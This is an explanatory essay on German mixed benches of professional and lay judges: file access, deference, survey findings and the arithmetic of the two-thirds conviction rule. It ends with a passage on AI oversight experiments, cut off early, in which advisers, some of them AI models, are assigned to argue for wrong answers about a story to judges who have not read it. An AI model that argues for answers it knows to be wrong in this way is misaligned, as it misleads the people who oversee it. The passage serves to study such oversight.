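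There is even less evidence about mixed benches. The Mannheim researchers compared people who had read the file with people who had not, but they did not have the two groups deliberate together. On a German bench, the lay judge's fresh view helps the defendant only if it survives deliberation. Engel cites an experiment by Fujita and Hotta (2010), which found that lay participants who lack the professionals' pretrial information are at a disadvantage when they deliberate together. For example, a lay judge who thinks the neighbour in the burglary case sounded unsure may be right. But if the professional judge replies that the neighbour was quite definite on the night, the lay judge cannot answer him because she has not read the file, even though he should not be relying on it.

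Schünemann and Bandilla (1989), in *Perseverance in Courtroom Decisions*, concluded more radically that the best person to process the evidence neutrally was a judge who takes an active part in the trial but has no previous knowledge of the case. That matches neither the German system, where the active judge has read the whole file, nor the American one, where the judge leaves the questioning to the lawyers. It also leaves a practical problem, because somebody has to know which questions to ask.

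### Taiwan: a bench without a file

Taiwan's Citizen Judges Act, in force since 2023, deals with this problem by having the prosecution and the defence do most of the questioning. Three professional judges and six citizens hear the case together, and none of them receives the investigation file before the trial. In Taiwan's ordinary criminal trials, the prosecutor sends the file to the court with the indictment, so the professional judges can study it in advance, much as German professional judges do.

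In a citizen judge case, the prosecutor sends the court only the indictment, and must leave out anything likely to prejudice the judges. That would exclude the pages at issue in Elezi's trial. The prosecution shows its evidence to the defence, and the defence discloses what it plans to use. The professional judges then hold preparatory hearings with both sides to settle what is in dispute and which evidence to admit. At trial, the parties present that evidence to all nine judges at the same time by reading documents aloud, showing photographs and objects, and questioning witnesses. The judges, including the citizens, can also ask questions.

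In the burglary trial, a German presiding judge could ask about the red jacket because he has read the file. A Taiwanese judge wouldn't know about it, so the defence lawyer, who has seen the neighbour's statement, would have to notice that the jacket matters and bring it up. If the lawyer missed it because he was careless or overworked, nobody on the bench could raise it instead. The Taiwanese rule protects a defendant against a judge who has already made up his mind, but exposes him more to a bad lawyer.

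Some experimental evidence, though old and from a laboratory, favours letting the parties present the case. Engel mentions a 1972 study in which researchers deliberately prejudiced people against one side and then had them act as judges. They ended up less biased when two opposing parties presented the case than under an inquisitorial procedure, where the court runs the inquiry.

The Act still leaves the nine judges unequally informed. The professionals have spent the preparatory hearings listening to both sides argue about the issues and the evidence, including some evidence that the citizens will never hear of, so they begin the trial knowing roughly where it is going. This is a much smaller advantage than having read the whole file, but this kind of gap put lay participants at a disadvantage in Fujita and Hotta's experiment. The citizens' inexperience widens the gap. Hans, Diamond and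 colleagues (2024) note in *Judgment by Peers* that a lay judge in Taiwan serves for a single trial, so she has no time to learn a presiding judge's habits as a German lay judge can.

The voting rule gives the citizens some protection against being steered and the professionals some protection against the citizens. A conviction needs two-thirds of the votes, or six out of nine, including at least one professional and one citizen. The six citizens therefore cannot convict by themselves, and the three professionals need at least three citizens to join them. In a German local court, the two lay judges can outvote the professional, so they have more power to convict than Taiwan's six citizens.

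Conviction rates from the new courts cannot show the effect of withholding the file. The Act also introduced citizen judges, a new voting rule and party-led trials at the same time, so any of these could explain a change in the results. To isolate the effect, the courts would have to vary only the file rule, for instance by letting the professional judges read the file in some randomly chosen cases, and defendants are unlikely to agree to that.

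In Taiwan's court, no judge has read the file beforehand, so the judges have less reason to defer to anyone. An insurer would struggle to copy this when reviewing AI-assisted decisions, because a fraud-scoring system has always processed the woman's data before the clerk opens her claim. Even if the insurer hides the score from him for a while, his position remains closer to that of the German lay judge.

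## How often German lay judges change the result, with and without the file

If a lay judge's fresh view of the hearing is worth having, it should sometimes change a judgment. German judges deliberate in secret, so researchers have to ask the participants how often this happens. Presiding judges' answers are usually taken to mean that lay votes change about one verdict in seventy. Yet more than 70 per cent of the lay judges in one set of surveys said that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is a share of verdicts and the second is a share of lay judges.

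### What the presiding judges reported

In a study published in 1966, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked American judges whether they would have decided criminal cases differently from their juries. Casper and Zeisel (1972), in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*, similarly surveyed presiding judges in Germany about their experience with lay judges. Their most often quoted result is that lay votes changed the verdict in about 1.4 per cent of cases.

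Casper nevertheless concluded, in a passage Machura quotes, that "German lay judges exercise independent judgment in criminal cases" and serve a purpose comparable to that of American juries. Opponents of lay judges draw the opposite conclusion from the survey evidence. In Rönnau's summary, they argue that lay judges rarely ask searching questions or see a case differently from the professionals, and so do little to improve judgments.

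A verdict rate doesn't show how often lay judges change the result, because it leaves out the sentence, which may be the only thing in dispute when a defendant has confessed. If two lay judges persuade the professional judge to impose two and a half years instead of three, they have helped the defendant a lot, but the verdict is the same. The presiding judge also can't give a full account of their influence. He can report open disagreements, but not those a lay judge kept to herself, and he may not remember which of his opinions she influenced.

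Lay judges seem to disagree more when there are more of them. Until the mid-1970s, a court of three professionals and six lay judges tried the most serious crimes. *Mixed Court and Jury Court* (Langbein 1981) reports that Casper and Zeisel found greater divergence in the small amount of data they obtained from this court. Parliament then cut the number of lay judges from six to two, so the courts that try murder no longer use the arrangement in which lay judges disagreed most.

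### What the lay judges reported

In a 1993 study, the legal scholar Christoph Rennig asked whether cases would have ended differently without lay judges. He concluded that people perceived the lay judges' influence as fairly low. Machura (2009), in *Geschworenen- und Schöffengericht*, calls Rennig's work the most thorough on how German criminal benches reach decisions.

Machura borrowed the question for surveys of lay judges at two local courts, in Bochum and Frankfurt. Across the two courts, more than 70 per cent said that at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges. In Bochum, 151 lay judges filled in a questionnaire in 1996 and 1997, and he interviewed 51 of them. In Frankfurt, 417 answered in 1997. The Bochum court was friendly to lay judges, and those who served there tended to see offenders as people in need of reform. In Frankfurt, the professional judges were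 more intent on getting through cases quickly, and the lay judges were more punitive.

If lay votes change the verdict in 1.4 per cent of cases, a lay judge has to sit in about 85 cases to have a 70 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. Lay judges typically sit on four to eight days a year and often hear more than one case a day. In Frankfurt, just over half of those who answered were in their first year, and very few of them can have reached 85 cases.

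Machura's respondents were probably counting more than changed verdicts. The other explanation, that lay judges changed verdicts far more often in the 1990s than around 1970, is much less likely. A sentence that is a few months shorter also changes the result. Machura adds that respondents may have been thinking of other lay judges' influence as well as their own. People who have given up working days to sit in court also have a reason to believe that their work mattered.

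Andreas Glöckner and Miriam Landsberg, who ran decision experiments with 67 lay judges, also asked them about their experience in court. According to Machura, most said that they contributed to deliberations and voiced dissenting opinions. They would have favoured a different view from the professionals' in 4 to 5 per cent of all cases. This figure covers only disagreement that remained, so it excludes lay judges who persuaded the professional and those who gave up their own view so early that they no longer remember having had one.

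In a court of three, a lay judge who disagrees with the result can't change it by her vote alone. Suppose each of the two lay judges would prefer another result in 5 per cent of cases. Both would disagree with the result in one case in 400 if their disagreements were unrelated, and in one case in 20 if they always disagreed in the same cases. Real lay judges presumably fall between these extremes, because they hear the same witnesses but don't always react in the same way. Their power to change results therefore depends heavily on whether they find out in time that they agree with each other.

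### How lay judges win or lose an argument

Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, reports that the two lay judges have almost no chance of prevailing if they don't share a position at the start of the deliberation. A professional judge in the minority has a good chance of persuading one of the lay judges, while a lay judge in the minority is more likely to adopt the majority's view. Rennig calls his evidence anecdotal, but the pattern is plausible. In the burglary case, the professional needs to reassure only one of the two lay judges about the neighbour, and he has years of practice at explaining why a witness is reliable.

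The lay judges have few opportunities to discuss the case before that. They can talk to the professional and to each other during breaks, but they mostly stay silent in the courtroom, partly because they haven't seen the file and partly because a clumsy question can jeopardise the trial. Rönnau gives the example of a lay judge who asks a defendant why he punched the old lady. The question assumes he is guilty, so the defence can challenge the lay judge for bias and possibly end the trial. Some professionals therefore want the presiding judge to filter lay judges' questions. According to Machura, introductory courses for lay judges sometimes focus more on behaviour that could disqualify them than on how to take part. He thinks the fear is unnecessary, because lay judges don't show their feelings in court anyway.

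In their chapter *In the Name of the People* (2021), Machura and Rennig found that lay judges are most active during deliberation, especially if the presiding judge accepts them as equal partners. They seldom put forward extreme opinions. Because formal votes are rare, a lay judge with doubts has to raise them in a discussion that the presiding judge leads, and there may never be a point when everyone has to state a position.

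The professional judge also has an advantage unrelated to the file, because he is usually the only one who knows what sentences similar cases have led to. Lay judges often ask him about this, and one told Machura that a judge could use the answers to "decisively control and influence the decision-making". Research on Austrian mixed courts in the 1970s found that professionals there also cited the courts' usual practice to bring dissenting lay judges into line. A judge can add that a higher court would see the case differently. Both arguments may be sound, but a lay judge can't check them during the deliberation. Even if she had read the whole burglary file, she would still have to take his word for what burglars usually get. A published table of sentences would help her more with this than the file. More experienced lay judges rely less on such advice from the judge.

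Much depends on the presiding judge's manner. According to Machura, some presiding judges have taken an extra question from a colleague as an insult because it implied that they had overlooked something. Such a judge silences junior professional judges as well as lay judges. Unlike lay judges, the junior professionals also have to worry about their performance reviews, which the presiding judge writes.

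About 80 per cent of lay judges in Bochum and Frankfurt rated cooperation with the presiding judge on their last sitting day as good or very good. These ratings are not evidence of influence, because a satisfied lay judge may never have tried to change anything. Machura also measured how readily lay judges accept what people in authority tell them. In Frankfurt, the more deferential ones took part less in deliberations but reported more satisfaction with their earlier work. Machura found no such link in Bochum and did not find this trait to be a major influence overall.

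A professional judge outvoted by the lay judges still announces the judgment and writes the reasons, and can use either to contest the result. Some presiding judges have signalled their displeasure by replacing the usual opening words, "The court has", with "Nevertheless, the court of lay judges has". Others have let the losing party know that they disagreed with the decision. Rennig points out that a professional judge cannot cancel a decision by the lay majority, even an obviously wrong conviction. But the judge can write deliberately flawed reasons to invite an appeal, and this can work against an acquittal or a lenient sentence as well as against a conviction.

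Rennig wanted researchers to find out how many outvoted judges do this, and why. Without such a count, nobody can say whether the abuse is common or only rumored. Just hearing that it happens may also discourage lay judges. One proposal is for lay judges to sign at least an outline of the reasons straight after the deliberation. An insurer could have the same problem if a clerk rejected a fraud score and the department that runs the scoring system then drafted the explanation.

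Lay judges sometimes have no chance to influence the result because the professionals have already settled the case without them. *Die Rolle der Schöffen bei Absprachen im Strafprozess* (2023), a study of plea deals based on an online survey of almost 9,000 lay judges from every German state, found that they rarely have the influence they should and often serve as mere extras. According to Universität Tübingen (2023), only a fifth of the deals took place openly in the main hearing, as the law requires, and in 14 per cent of cases the professionals did not involve the lay judges at all. Two-thirds of lay judges reported deals with illegal contents, such as an agreement on which offence the defendant had committed.

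A clear majority of these lay judges still considered their office important, perhaps because they had good experiences in trials without a deal. Asking lay judges whether they value their work reveals very little about whether professional judges let them do it.

### Administrative courts, where lay judges may read the file

Lay judges also sit in Germany's administrative courts, where people challenge decisions by public authorities. There they have the right to read the file, and many people consider it necessary. In 2000, Machura surveyed 301 of these lay judges in the western state of Hesse and the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, and asked many of the same questions as in Bochum and Frankfurt.

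| | Local criminal courts | Administrative courts |
|---|---|---|
| Lay judges surveyed | 568 | 301 |
| Typical bench | 1 professional, 2 lay judges | 3 professionals, 2 lay judges |
| Majority needed | Two-thirds against a defendant | Simple majority |
| Access to the file | Normally none | Yes |
| Said at least some cases would have ended differently without lay judges | More than 70% | About half |

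The lay judges with access to the file reported less influence than those without it. This comparison alone is weak evidence about the file's effect, because the courts differ in many other ways. In an administrative court, the three professionals can always outvote the two lay judges, and they have usually met to discuss the case before the lay judges arrive. Earlier researchers found administrative judges rather hostile to lay participation. The cases may also depend more on points of law, and lay judges in these courts do not vote against the law once the professionals tell them it is clear. Access to the file does not outweigh these differences, but it might still give lay judges more influence than they would have without it.

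A better comparison is between administrative lay judges who read the file and those who did not. In Machura's survey, 23 per cent said they had read it before the hearing, 28 per cent during it, and 10 per cent both before and during. If these groups do not overlap, about four in ten had not read the file, though they were entitled to. Those who first opened it during the hearing had to read while people were talking.

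This should worry anyone who thinks giving reviewers access to the records solves the problem. Rönnau mentions practical questions that supporters of access for criminal lay judges tend to leave open, including when lay judges would read the file and how the state would pay them for the time. Supporters also generally don't want to make reading compulsory. An insurance clerk who can open the woman's records with a button, but has four minutes for each claim, has much the same kind of access.

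Machura then used a statistical analysis that considers several factors together to find what distinguished lay judges who had got a dissenting opinion accepted. Those who had read at least part of the file succeeded more often than those who had not. So did younger lay judges, those who voiced different opinions more often, and those who felt that the professionals accepted them and that the presiding judge gave them enough opportunity to speak. Lay judges who usually found the courts' decisions in line with their expectations also reported more success, which suggests that modest disagreements fare better than radical ones. Years of service, sex and formal education made no difference. Lay judges in two of the courts succeeded noticeably less often than those elsewhere.

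This is the most direct evidence that the file helps lay judges to influence a decision. The obvious objection is self-selection, since a conscientious, stubborn person is more likely both to read a file in advance and to argue. The analysis partly addresses this by accounting for how often people voiced a different opinion. Among lay judges who speak up equally often, those who read the file still seem to have more influence. If reading also gives people the confidence to speak up, the analysis may understate the effect of reading.

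Other explanations remain possible. A lay judge who already disagreed with the professionals may have opened the file during the hearing to look for support, in which case the disagreement led to the reading. A presiding judge who makes it easy for lay judges to read the file may also be more willing to listen to them. The questionnaires partly measure this through lay judges' impressions of how the professionals treated them, but a lay judge who has just won an argument is likely to remember the presiding judge as fair.

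All the answers are also self-reports, and someone who spent an evening reading the file has a reason to remember it as useful. Machura cautions that the disagreements people reported were not necessarily serious, and administrative lay judges seldom prevailed against a professional at all. A successful dissent may have changed only one sentence in the judgment, and the dissenter may have been wrong. The Mannheim experiments suggest that reading a file can fix a judge's view too early, and the court does not improve if a lay judge argues more effectively for a prejudice.

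Evidence from other branches of the courts does not settle whether reading the file gives lay judges more influence. Lay judges in the commercial courts study the files and take an active part in hearings and deliberations, but they are also experienced business people whose knowledge the professionals respect. In Saxony-Anhalt, most of the professional judges had come from the West after reunification, so only the lay judges were familiar with the old East German system and its legal practices, at a time when the courts were full of cases about the transition. But lay judges in the East tended to be more deferential, and the deferential ones voiced dissenting opinions less often, which would have limited the influence of their knowledge.

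The survey gives moderate support for letting lay judges read files if the aim is to help them argue. It cannot show how much the file would help in a criminal court, where two lay judges can already block a conviction.

### Why agreement is hard to interpret

If the figure of 1.4 per cent is about right, there are two possible explanations. One is that the lay judges come to defer to the presiding judge's view because he knows more and leads the discussion. The other is that the judges mostly agree because there is little to disagree about, and that when lay judges do have an effect, it comes too early to show up in a count of changed verdicts.

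Machura favours the second explanation. Screening before trial removes most weak cases, and many of the remaining defendants confess. Lay judges also tend to share the professionals' general outlook. He objects to American scholars who judge mixed courts by how often lay judges outvote professionals, because American juries do not hear the easy cases that end in a plea bargain.

American figures still give a rough idea of how often lay people and professionals disagree when they decide separately. *Judge Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, which covers more than 300 trials in four places, found that judge and jury agreed in over 70 per cent of them. When they disagreed, the jury acquitted where the judge would have convicted much more often than the reverse.

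An invented example shows how much of the difference easy cases can explain. Suppose that in 60 of 100 German trials the defendant confesses and nobody on the bench doubts their guilt. If lay judges disagreed with the professional in 30 per cent of the other 40 trials, the highest rate for American juries, there would be 12 disagreements. If lay judges changed the verdict in 1.4 per cent of all trials, only about one in nine of these disagreements would lead to a changed verdict. German screening probably reduces the 12 considerably. But unless it removes nearly all of them, most of the remaining disagreements must disappear during deliberation, mostly in the professional's favour. If German lay judges resemble American jurors, many of the doubts that disappear are about guilt.

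That is not necessarily deference. A lay judge who thinks that theft requires a broken lock will change her mind when the professional judge explains the law, and she should. She is deferring if she still finds the neighbour unconvincing but assumes that the professional must know better. Both cases end in a unanimous judgment, and neither adds to the number of changed verdicts. Deals that the professionals make without the lay judges don't add to it either, so the rate of disagreement can be very low because the lay judges weren't consulted.

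The effect of lay judges outnumbering professionals is better evidence for deference. Machura considers it proven that lay judges have most influence when they are a clear majority. When they are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can settle the case among themselves. If agreement came only from easy cases and similar opinions, it should make little difference who is in the majority. Differences in the crimes that larger benches try don't seem to explain the effect. The old court with six lay judges dealt with very serious offences, as today's grand criminal divisions do, yet Casper and Zeisel found more divergence in the old court, where lay judges were the majority. They had little data from that court, but it is consistent with the other evidence.

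Lay judges may also influence a decision before any disagreement arises. Rönnau argues that professional judges have to explain their reasoning simply enough for lay judges to follow, and that a judge who cannot do this has good reason to rephrase or reconsider it. He also thinks that the presence of lay judges keeps senior professionals from becoming careless and following the same line of reasoning every time. For example, a judge might drop a weak argument because he can imagine how the two lay judges would react. This kind of influence is plausible, but it is also a convenient claim for defenders of lay judges, because no count of disagreements could provide evidence against it.

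Screening probably explains much of the agreement. Lay judges probably have some influence on sentences and on how professional judges reason, but they also seem to defer to them more often than their equal votes would suggest. The rate of changed verdicts isn't enough to work out how much each factor contributes, and the same is true of an official's override rate.

To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know what each lay judge thought before the professional judge spoke. Each lay judge could write down a verdict and a sentence as soon as the closing speeches ended, and researchers could compare these notes with the judgment. Because deliberations are secret, this would probably require a change in the law or a large number of mock trials. An insurer can do this more easily, by asking the clerk to assess the woman's claim before showing him the score of 81, and recording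 his assessment both before and after he sees it.

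## The two-thirds rule, worked through with numbers

Two lay judges who vote together can stop any German criminal court from convicting, even one with three professional judges. This power comes from the two-thirds rule in section 263 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which, in the University of Nottingham's English text, applies to "any decision against a defendant" on guilt or its legal consequences.

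### How many votes a conviction takes

Two-thirds of four or five votes is not a whole number, so the effective threshold in the larger courts is higher than two-thirds. The vote totals below come from *Merkblatt für Schöffen* (2022), a leaflet for lay judges from the Landgericht Bremen, a regional court.

| Bench | Votes needed to convict | Simple majority | Blocking vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 professional, 2 lay judges | 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 |
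| 2 professionals, 2 lay judges | 3 of 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 professionals, 2 lay judges | 4 of 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two votes block a conviction in every court. The professionals are always one vote short of a conviction, so they need a lay judge to join them. The lay judges can convict on their own only in the smallest court. They need one professional to join them on a bench of four and two on a bench of five.

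Only the five-member court needs more votes than a simple majority. The extra vote matters a great deal, because under a simple majority the three professional judges could convict even if both lay judges voted against it.

On the four-member bench, the presiding judge has the casting vote in a two-two split on questions that need only a simple majority. He has no casting vote on guilt, which requires a two-thirds majority, so a tie acquits the defendant even if both professional judges voted to convict.

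Except in homicide cases, a grand criminal division can sit with two professional judges instead of three. In a 1998 decision published by HRR-Strafrecht, the Federal Court of Justice left trial courts wide discretion over the number and said it would intervene only if the choice was objectively arbitrary. The choice changes the share of votes needed to convict, which is three-quarters with two professionals and four-fifths with three.

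The two-thirds rule covers more than the verdict. If a defendant charged with assault pleads self-defence, the court needs a two-thirds majority to reject the plea, because section 263 treats circumstances that rule out or reduce liability as part of the question of guilt. According to Landgericht Bremen, the rule also applies to decisions on probation. It does not apply to whether the limitation period has expired, or to rulings during the hearing. Three professional judges can therefore outvote both lay judges and refuse to hear another witness, but they need at least one lay judge's vote to convict.

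### The second most lenient sentence

Judges who agree on guilt may propose several sentences. If none has two-thirds of the votes, the court adds the votes for the harshest proposal to those for the next harshest, and so on until a proposal has two-thirds. Landgericht Bremen gives the example of a five-member court in which two judges want a year in prison, two want eight months and one wants six months. The two votes for a year count towards eight months, which then has four votes and becomes the sentence. If three judges want six months and two want four, the sentence is four months, because the milder proposal applies when there are only two and neither has two-thirds.

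Because two votes are always enough to block a proposal, the sentence is always the second most lenient one proposed, counting each judge's proposal separately. If the professional judge in the burglary case wants two and a half years, one lay judge two years and the other eighteen months, the man gets two years. Two lay judges who agree on a milder sentence than the professionals want will always get it, but a lay judge who wants a milder sentence than everyone else cannot impose it.

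A lay judge who voted to acquit the accused burglar must still vote on his sentence if the court convicts him. Section 195 of the Courts Constitution Act forbids judges to refuse a vote because they lost an earlier one. Her vote for a light sentence counts as much as any other judge's, so she can still help him.

### Who votes first

Under section 197 of the Act, lay judges vote before professional judges, except that a rapporteur, a professional judge assigned to prepare the case for the others, votes first (translation by the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection). On a larger bench with a rapporteur, the lay judges therefore hear the vote of one of the people who know the file best before they cast their own.

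Letting junior members vote first is an old idea. According to Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits*, the most junior judges of the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, voted first so that the greatest judge would not sway the rest. *Strafprozessrecht DDR Lehrmaterial* (1969), an East German textbook, gives the same reason for having lay judges vote before professionals, and holds that the more authority a judge has, the later he should vote.

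The voting order applies only to the formal vote, and by then the lay judges usually know the presiding judge's opinion. A written vote before the discussion would protect their independence better.

### An innocent defendant before five judges

Nobody knows how often German judges vote to convict innocent people, but invented error rates can show how the threshold works. Suppose the defendant is innocent, each professional judge votes guilty with probability 0.2, each lay judge does so with probability 0.3, and the judges err independently. These rates are high to make the differences easier to see.

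In the court of one professional and two lay judges, both lay judges are wrong in 9 per cent of cases (0.3 × 0.3), and they then convict whatever the professional thinks. In another 42 per cent, exactly one lay judge is wrong, and the court convicts only if the professional is wrong too, which adds 8.4 per cent (0.42 × 0.2). The court therefore convicts wrongly in 17.4 per cent of cases, slightly better than the 20 per cent for a professional sitting alone.

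That small advantage would disappear if each lay judge wrongly voted guilty more than a third of the time. This court would then convict more innocent people than the professional would alone.

Suppose the defendant is guilty, and each professional judge votes guilty with probability 0.9 and each lay judge with probability 0.8. The same arithmetic gives the following results.

| Bench and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
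|---|---|---|
| Professional alone | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 + 2, two votes needed | 17.4% | 7.2% |
| 2 + 2, simple majority with casting vote | 13.6% | 4.6% |
| 2 + 2, two-thirds rule | 4.9% | 10.7% |
| 3 + 2, simple majority | 9.2% | 2.0% |
| 3 + 2, two-thirds rule | 1.3% | 14.5% |

In the five-member court, the two-thirds rule cuts wrongful convictions from 9.2 to 1.3 per cent but raises missed convictions from 2.0 to 14.5 per cent. Whether this is a good exchange depends partly on how many defendants are guilty. If 900 out of 1,000 are, the rule spares about eight innocent people and lets about 112 more guilty ones go free, or 14 for each innocent person spared. If only 800 are guilty, the ratio falls to about six to one. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that standard, the rule is justified if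 800 defendants are guilty, but not if 900 are.

### Judges who make the same mistake

Larger courts do better in this example because their members make their mistakes independently. The French mathematician Condorcet established the general principle, now called his jury theorem, in 1785. If every voter is more likely to be right than wrong and they judge independently, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches certainty. If each person is wrong 30 per cent of the time, a majority of five is wrong 16 per cent of the time and a majority of eleven about 8 per cent. If people are more often wrong than right, larger groups do worse.

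Judges on the same bench don't make entirely separate mistakes, because they hear the same witnesses and the professionals may have read the same misleading file. Suppose the three professionals in the five-member court always agree, and are wrong together in 20 per cent of cases. An innocent defendant is then convicted if the professionals are wrong and at least one lay judge votes with them. This happens in 10.2 per cent of cases, about eight times the earlier figure of 1.3 per cent.

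The two-thirds rule is still a good trade-off in this situation. Three professionals who always agree are in effect one judge, and under simple majority they would decide every case alone and convict 20 per cent of innocent defendants. Under the two-thirds rule, at least one lay judge must also vote to convict, which nearly halves that rate and raises missed convictions only from 10 to 13.6 per cent. With 900 guilty defendants out of 1,000, about three more guilty people go free for each innocent person spared, compared with 14 when all five judges made mistakes independently.

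Austria's ordinary mixed court has one professional and two lay judges, according to JUSLINE's *§ 32 StPO Landesgericht als Geschworenen- und Schöffengericht*, and decides by majority. Under the provision in JUSLINE's *§ 41 StPO*, however, it cannot find a defendant guilty against the presiding judge's vote, so a conviction needs the votes of the professional and at least one lay judge. With the invented error rates, that again gives 10.2 per cent wrongful convictions, compared with 17.4 per cent in the German court of the same size. The two lay judges can still acquit over the professional's objection.

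Lay judges can also lose their independence by deferring to the professional judge. In the German three-member court, suppose each lay judge copies the professional's vote half the time and otherwise forms her own view. When the professional is wrong about an innocent defendant, at least one lay judge joins him in 88 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent without copying. When he is right, copying helps the defendant, because the two lay judges are less likely to outvote the professional and convict. Overall, copying raises the wrongful conviction rate from 17.4 to 19.4 per cent. The rate for the professional alone is 20 per cent, so the lay judges lose most of their already small effect.

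Copying raises wrongful convictions more in the five-member court with three professionals who always agree, from 10.2 to 17.6 per cent. The surveys suggest that German lay judges defer to some extent but don't show how much, so the true effect could be well above or below these figures.

An insurer that had three clerks vote on the woman's burglary claim would face the same problem. If all three follow the fraud score, and the score wrongly marks 20 per cent of honest claims as fraudulent, the clerks will refuse all of those claims even if refusal requires a unanimous vote.

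### When a unanimous vote is weaker evidence

Under a rule of the Sanhedrin, a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict. Dewan explains the rule as a defence against a ruler or prosecutor who controls the court. Such a person can easily make every judge vote guilty but would find it harder to arrange a convincing dissent. A single vote for acquittal is therefore a sign that the judges were free to disagree. In Dewan's model, once control of the court is likely enough, a unanimous vote is weaker evidence of guilt than a vote with one dissenter.

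German judges who follow their presiding judge are a milder case, because he is usually trying to get the answer right, but a unanimous vote can still be weaker evidence of guilt than a four-to-one vote. Take the five-member court with independent votes, but suppose that in one case in ten the other four copy the presiding judge. A four-to-one vote for guilt would then be about 32 times as likely with a guilty defendant as with an innocent one, while a unanimous vote for guilt would be only about 25 times as likely.

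Germany could hardly adopt the Sanhedrin's rule, because its judges talk until they agree. They may be unanimous because the evidence is overwhelming, or because one judge has persuaded another with a good argument. But the calculation is a reason to record how each member voted before the discussion. If a bench starts at four to one and ends at five to none, an appeal court learns more from seeing both votes than from seeing only the final one.

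### Voting against one's own doubts

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) argues that requiring unanimity instead of a two-thirds majority can make convicting an innocent defendant more likely when jurors think strategically. In their model, a juror knows that under unanimity her vote changes the result only if all the others vote guilty. If they do, they have probably seen strong signs of guilt, so she may decide that her own doubts are mistaken and vote guilty too. When several jurors reason like this, each relies on the others' judgment and none of them reports their doubts.

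If twelve jurors each have a 70 per cent chance of forming the right impression and vote honestly, a unanimity rule convicts about one in two million innocent defendants. If they vote strategically, start with guilt and innocence equally likely, and convict whenever they think guilt more likely than not, the model gives a wrongful conviction rate of about 21 per cent under the same rule. Honest voting with only seven votes needed to convict gives about 4 per cent. If the strategic jurors must be 90 per cent sure under unanimity, they convict only about 0.5 per cent of innocent defendants, but they also acquit 86 per cent of guilty ones.

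Under any fixed threshold short of unanimity, mistakes in the model disappear as the jury grows. But under unanimity, the risk of convicting an innocent person never falls to zero, however large the jury. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls this result the "Jury Paradox".

The German rule is less vulnerable to this reasoning. A lay judge on the five-member bench might start out thinking guilt and innocence equally likely, then lean towards innocence after hearing the evidence. Her vote matters only if exactly three of the other four vote guilty. In that case, with the error rates used above and if the others vote honestly, she should put the probability of guilt at 74 per cent, which is too low to convict. If conviction required all five votes, the same calculation would put the probability of guilt at nearly 99 per cent.

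But she is not completely safe from it. If she knows that nine out of ten defendants who reach trial are guilty, the figure under the German rule rises from 74 to 96 per cent. A lay judge who trusts pretrial screening therefore has a seemingly rational argument for ignoring her own doubts.

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) answered that real juries differ from the model in two ways. Jurors talk before they vote, and a jury that cannot agree usually causes a mistrial rather than an acquittal. With these features added, jurors can again have good reason to vote honestly. Only the first difference applies in Germany, where a failed vote to convict is an acquittal. A lay judge who wants to know whether the others believed the neighbour can ask them instead of guessing from their votes.

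Discussion helps only if people say what they think. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that unanimity does not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had assumed. In Germany, the presiding judge's authority may discourage discussion whatever the voting threshold.

People sometimes vote as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, groups of three or six voted on a jury-like problem under majority or unanimity rule, with or without discussing it first. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence.

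In a small group, however, unanimity can convict fewer innocent people than majority rule. With three jurors instead of twelve, and the same requirement that guilt be more likely than not, strategic voting under unanimity gives a wrongful conviction rate of 14 per cent, against 22 per cent for honest voting under majority rule. The paradox is therefore a good reason to be wary of requiring unanimity from large panels, but a weak objection to requiring four votes out of five. Deference is probably the greater danger on a German bench, because a lay judge can assume that the professionals know better without reasoning strategically about votes.

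### Decisions that suit a protective majority

A two-thirds rule like the German one needs a decision that is clearly against one person, such as a conviction. But many decisions help one person by harming another. If two parents both want custody of a child, requiring more votes to decide against the mother means requiring fewer to decide against the father. The Talmudic rules that Dewan describes made this distinction. In capital cases, a majority of one could acquit, but a conviction needed a majority of two. In disputes over money, a majority of one was enough for either side.

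The two-thirds rule also requires a safe default, meaning a result people can accept when the vote fails. In a criminal court the default is acquittal, which sometimes frees a dangerous person but fits the principle that the prosecution must prove its case. A panel deciding whether to remove a child from a violent home has no such default, because if too few members vote for removal, the child stays there and may be harmed.

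Refusing an insurance claim is closer to a conviction. It is a decision against the woman whose flat was burgled, and if the panel cannot agree to refuse, the insurer can pay her 2,400 euros. Some dishonest customers will also be paid, but the insurer can estimate that cost and spread it across other customers' premiums.

The insurer must also choose carefully which decision needs a two-thirds majority. Suppose it has a panel of five who vote independently and have the same error rates as the German court. If four votes are needed to refuse a claim, the panel wrongly refuses 1.3 per cent of honest claims. If four votes are needed to approve a claim, the same panel wrongly refuses 35 per cent of them.

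## Experiments in which people judge answers about a text they cannot read

A voting rule can protect a defendant only if the people who vote can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Lay judges and reviewers have to do this while knowing less than the colleague or system that prepared the case. AI researchers have tested whether people can do it, because they expect humans to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In the best-known experiments, participants who have not read a long story choose between two answers to a question about it. Advisers who have read the story, either people or AI models, try to persuade them. In consultancy, one adviser argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. In debate, two advisers each argue for a different answer.

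The participant is in much the same position as a lay judge without the file, except that a lay judge hears the witnesses herself, while the participant sees only the passages the advisers choose to quote.

### One round, step by step

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In an invented example, the question is why a captain turns her ship around, and the two possible answers are that she wants to rescue a crewman or that she fears a trial at home. The researchers randomly assigned one answer to each of the two advisers, so one adviser had to defend an answer he knew was wrong.

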